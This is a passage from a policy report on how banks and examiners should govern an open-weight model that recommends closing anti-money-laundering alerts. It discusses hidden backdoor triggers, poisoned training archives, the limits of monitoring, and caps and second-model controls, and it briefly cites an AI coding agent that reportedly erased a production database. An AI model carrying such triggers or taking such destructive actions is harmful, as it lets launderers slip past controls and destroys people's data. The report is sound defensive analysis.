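Here c is the cap, s is the share of closures that investigators reopen, d is the chance that they recognise a wrong closure, and r is the number of wrong closures they must find before the bank suspends the model. If c = $5,000, s = 10%, d = 80% and r = 3, the expected amount is at most $187,500. Reopening only 1% of closures raises this upper bound to about $1.9 million. Keeping the 10% sample but raising the cap to $100,000 makes it $3.75 million.

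The formula doesn't include the probability that the model contains a backdoor, so the estimate holds even if every scan missed one. However, the bank has to apply the cap across a customer's linked accounts over a period, because launderers routinely split large sums into small payments.

### A second model

The bank could require two models to agree before it closes an alert. Suppose each model wrongly closes 5% of the alerts that need escalation. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those alerts. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both are wrong on 5%, and the second model has added nothing. Two models that share an ancestor could fall anywhere in this range. In general,

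share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each model and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 to 1. A correlation of only 0.3 raises the combined rate to about 1.7%, nearly seven times the independent figure.

The worst case is a trigger that both models inherited from a shared ancestor, because both would fail on every alert that contained it. An unrelated model would still escalate about 95% of those alerts. The bank should therefore use an independence test to check that the two models come from different bases.

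Even with different base models, both models may learn the same trigger if the bank fine-tunes them on the same archive of old alerts and a launderer has planted a phrase in it. Training the second model on different cases would help, and a simple statistical model that never reads the payment reference would avoid the problem altogether.

The bank can measure how often the two models make the same ordinary mistakes by running both on 400 old alerts that needed escalation. If their mistakes are independent, the bank should expect both to miss the same alert about once. If both miss the same eight alerts, the combined miss rate is 2%, and independent mistakes would produce at least that many shared misses in only about one in 100,000 such tests. Requiring both models to agree before closing an alert also increases unnecessary escalations. If each model unnecessarily escalates 10% of harmless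 alerts, and those mistakes are independent, the combined rate is 19%.

### A tested replacement

A kill switch is of little use if the bank can't handle the work without the model. Suppose an analyst takes five minutes to review an alert with the model and ten without it. For a bank with 50,000 alerts a month, switching the model off adds about 4,200 hours of work a month, or the work of roughly 28 full-time analysts. A long backlog would delay reports to the authorities, which American banks generally must file within 30 days of detecting the facts that call for them.

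For more consequential uses, the OCC suggests that a bank may document and test how it would suspend a system and continue without it. Anand and colleagues report that European supervisors are also pressing for better recovery plans. The most convincing test is to run a replacement on live alerts for a day or two each quarter. A clean copy of the alert model's base model would be the easiest replacement to prepare. It would protect the bank against tampering by the uploader, but not against a fault in the base model or in the bank's archive.

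### Monitoring and advance testing

Bankers would like supervisors to put less weight on testing before launch. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, a note for the Consumer Bankers Association, Johnson argues that banks may not be able to test every scenario in advance because generative models keep changing and can give different answers to the same input. Johnson proposes compensating with continuous monitoring, ongoing audits and circuit breakers that stop a failing system. This proposal has a lot of merit, because live alerts include cases that no validator would think to invent, and a bank that delays the launch for a year to do more tests learns nothing about them. But the argument about constant change hardly applies to a downloaded model.

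The more serious objection is that a rare trigger may cause harm before monitoring detects it. Johnson repeats an example from Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, in which an AI coding agent reportedly erased a production database in nine seconds. NAIC (2026) records a similar warning to insurance regulators that year that one error by an agent can set off others before a person can intervene.

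The alert model would fail slowly and unnoticed. If it recommends closing 90% of 50,000 alerts a month, chance alone moves the monthly rate by about 0.13 percentage points (one standard deviation), while twenty extra closures move it by 0.04 points. A circuit breaker sensitive enough to detect those twenty closures would constantly be set off by chance. Reopening closed alerts works better but can take months, as the table above shows.

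Only advance testing can find a trigger before a launderer uses it, and caps and permissions reduce the damage if the testing misses it.

### The examination file

An examiner could put the evidence about the alert model on one page. The figures come from the earlier examples, except those for the planted backdoors, which are made up for this one.

| Unknown | Question | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Limit |
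|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Does some input make the model close alerts it should escalate? | The weights match a known base model. Scans found nothing, but the same scans found only 11 of 20 backdoors that the bank planted in copies | Triggers based on a topic, long triggers, and makers who tested against the same scanners | A person approves every closure, with a value cap and a second model |
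| Training data | Do the test scores reflect skill or memory? | 81% correct on company alerts from after the download, against 80% for the control model | Legality of the data, and biases that nobody tested for | Only the kinds of alert in the test, with name-swap tests every quarter |
| Later changes | Is the bank running the build it tested? | The hashes match, and the bank rejected a compressed version that changed 12% of decisions | Changes in the alerts themselves and in the surrounding software | The server loads only the registered build, and approval lapses if a change exceeds the bank's limits |

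The evidence on later changes is the strongest, because a matching hash proves which file the bank is running. The examiner can confirm the rest by choosing ten old alerts and asking the bank to reproduce the recorded recommendations. The evidence on training data is decent but can't resolve the legal question.

The evidence on hidden behaviour is the weakest. Finding 11 of 20 planted backdoors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 32% to 77%. If the bank initially put the chance of a backdoor in the model at 1%, the clean scans should lower it only to about 0.45%, and hardly at all if the maker had prepared for them. The examiner has to base the limits on the model's use on this remaining doubt, since more testing of the same kind won't reduce it much.

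An examiner should also look for failed tests, and be more suspicious of a file that has none. The rejection of the compressed version is a good sign because it shows that someone at the bank had the authority to stop a change.

### The decision for three uses

The bank could use the alert model to draft notes now. The analyst decides what to do with an alert, the model turns the decision and the supporting facts into a note, and the analyst reads the note before filing it. A backdoor could still make the model leave out a fact, but the analyst has just studied the case and could notice the omission. If the model instead summarises the alert before the analyst has read it, the summary can omit the one payment that matters, and the analyst is relying on that summary to make the decision.

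Letting the model recommend closure is acceptable only for a limited time and with all the limits above: a cap of about $5,000, a 10% sample of closures, and agreement from an unrelated second model. The bank should also set a date, perhaps six months away, for replacing the anonymous derivative. It could switch to the control model, whose developer it can name and which is about one percentage point less accurate, or repeat its own fine-tuning on a clean copy of the base model. One percentage point of accuracy seems too little to justify a doubt about the uploader that the bank can't resolve. After the replacement, the bank could raise the cap gradually if the reopened alerts gave no cause for concern.

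The bank should not let the model close alerts without analyst review, and the model's ordinary errors are a bigger reason for this than the backdoor. In the comparison of builds, the approved version wrongly closed 40 of the 400 alerts that needed escalation. If 5% of the bank's 50,000 monthly alerts need escalation, the model would wrongly close 250 a month at that rate, more than ten times the 20 that a trigger causes in the earlier example. Analysts who caught 75% of these errors would reduce them to about 63. Before relying on that comparison, the examiner should ask how many such alerts the analysts miss when they work without the model. Even a more accurate model would need a known maker before it closed alerts of any size alone, because no analyst would be there to catch a wrong closure caused by a trigger.

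All three decisions concern the same file with the same hash. They differ because the uses vary in their consequences and in the amount of human supervision, factors the OCC suggests using to classify risk. Provenance matters most for the middle use, where a good substitute is available and the bank has to justify not choosing it.

### Who could test better than one bank

A single bank tests few models, so it gets little practice at finding backdoors. Some supervisors already run facilities where firms can try out AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority offers a computing sandbox and a scheme for testing systems in live markets, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has a sandbox for generative AI. These facilities help firms develop new uses for AI, but they don't specialise in searching weights for triggers.

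A supervisor's laboratory could test a bank's validators by giving them several clean models and one with a planted backdoor, then checking whether they identify the right one. This would be more useful than repeating each bank's scans. Blind contests among researchers work in much the same way. A few rounds would probably give an examiner better evidence about a validation team than a long written description of its methods, but no supervisor appears to do this yet.

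Government AI institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have more technical expertise and would be well suited to searching popular base models for backdoors. But they are unlikely to spend time on a renamed derivative with a few hundred downloads. They would also need banks to supply realistic alerts.

Banks could use a shared register of tested builds to pool their testing, which the 2023 third-party guidance already allows. Each entry would give the hashes, the base model, the tests with their versions and settings, and the share of planted backdoors the tests detected. Testing 200 widely used builds a year, at ten working days each, would take only about nine full-time people.

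The register would also provide a way to recall a faulty model, which open weights lack. If one bank found a working trigger, the register could alert every other bank whose model had a matching hash or the same base model. American banks can already share information about suspected money laundering with each other under a legal safe harbour, so they could probably share suspicious phrases from payment references too.

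The register would have to keep some of its tests secret from attackers. It could also increase the risk of a shared fault by steering many banks towards the same few models.

The closest proposal under discussion is the FDIC's idea of a standards body for banks' technology providers. *FinReg Focus*, a newsletter from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, describes the proposal as early-stage. It says the body would reduce duplicated checks and give supervisors a broader view of common providers, but wouldn't replace each bank's own risk analysis. To cover models with no company behind them, the body would also need a separate branch.

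### Staff and liability

Examiners need enough expertise to tell a good scan from a bad one. Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says the council that coordinates American bank examinations has reported giving examiners several opportunities for AI training. A contributor to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* says people in supervision "are still learning" about the technology. In late 2025, the Federal Reserve planned to shrink its supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026. A central team of specialists who advise ordinary examiners looks more realistic than training every examiner to judge weight comparisons.

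If an official test clears a model that turns out to have a backdoor, the supervisor would rarely bear the loss. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable for federal regulators' oversight of a savings association because that oversight was discretionary. British law protects financial regulators from most claims for damages unless they act in bad faith. A private register would probably disclaim liability in its terms, as open-source developers do.

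That leaves the bank to bear the loss, which it might not be able to insure. Generative AI lawsuits in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and standard insurance policies leave significant gaps, according to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that American Banker cites. Banks might test a model less because an official body had already tested it, even though they would still bear the legal risk. An examiner can reduce that danger with wording such as "no objection to this use of this build under these limits", and should avoid describing the model itself as approved.

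### The dispute over examiners' criticism

When American examiners find a problem at a bank, they usually issue a matter requiring attention, a written criticism that the bank has to address. By August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC had adopted a joint rule on these criticisms and on what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice. Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) describes the rule as narrowing supervisory standards. Under the version proposed in October 2025, examiners could issue a criticism only for an actual violation of law or a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause the bank material financial harm.

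The OCC has since rewritten its manuals to match and, for the first time, published the one on matters requiring attention, according to another issue of Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*. It also clarified that a bank doesn't break the law merely by falling short of the agency's safety and soundness standards. The OCC can still take any enforcement action the law supports.

Law360 reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants the agencies to drop such policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. Supporters of the change think examiners spent too much time on paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as its peers. That could mean examiners spread their attention too thinly, or that they saw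 the problems but escalated them too slowly.

The critics' point about timing is a good one for open-weight models, because a missing record of who made a model seldom threatens a large bank's finances by itself. Under the proposed wording, an examiner would struggle to criticise the missing record before something went wrong. The examiner could still raise it informally, but the bank could ignore the advice.

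The alert model is an exception. American law requires banks to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls and an independent audit. An examiner can argue that a bank breaks this law if it lets a barely tested model of unknown origin close alerts, because its controls are inadequate even if no launderer has used a trigger. This supports Harker's view that examiners already have usable tools. Examiners would have a much weaker case if the bank used the same model to summarise market research.
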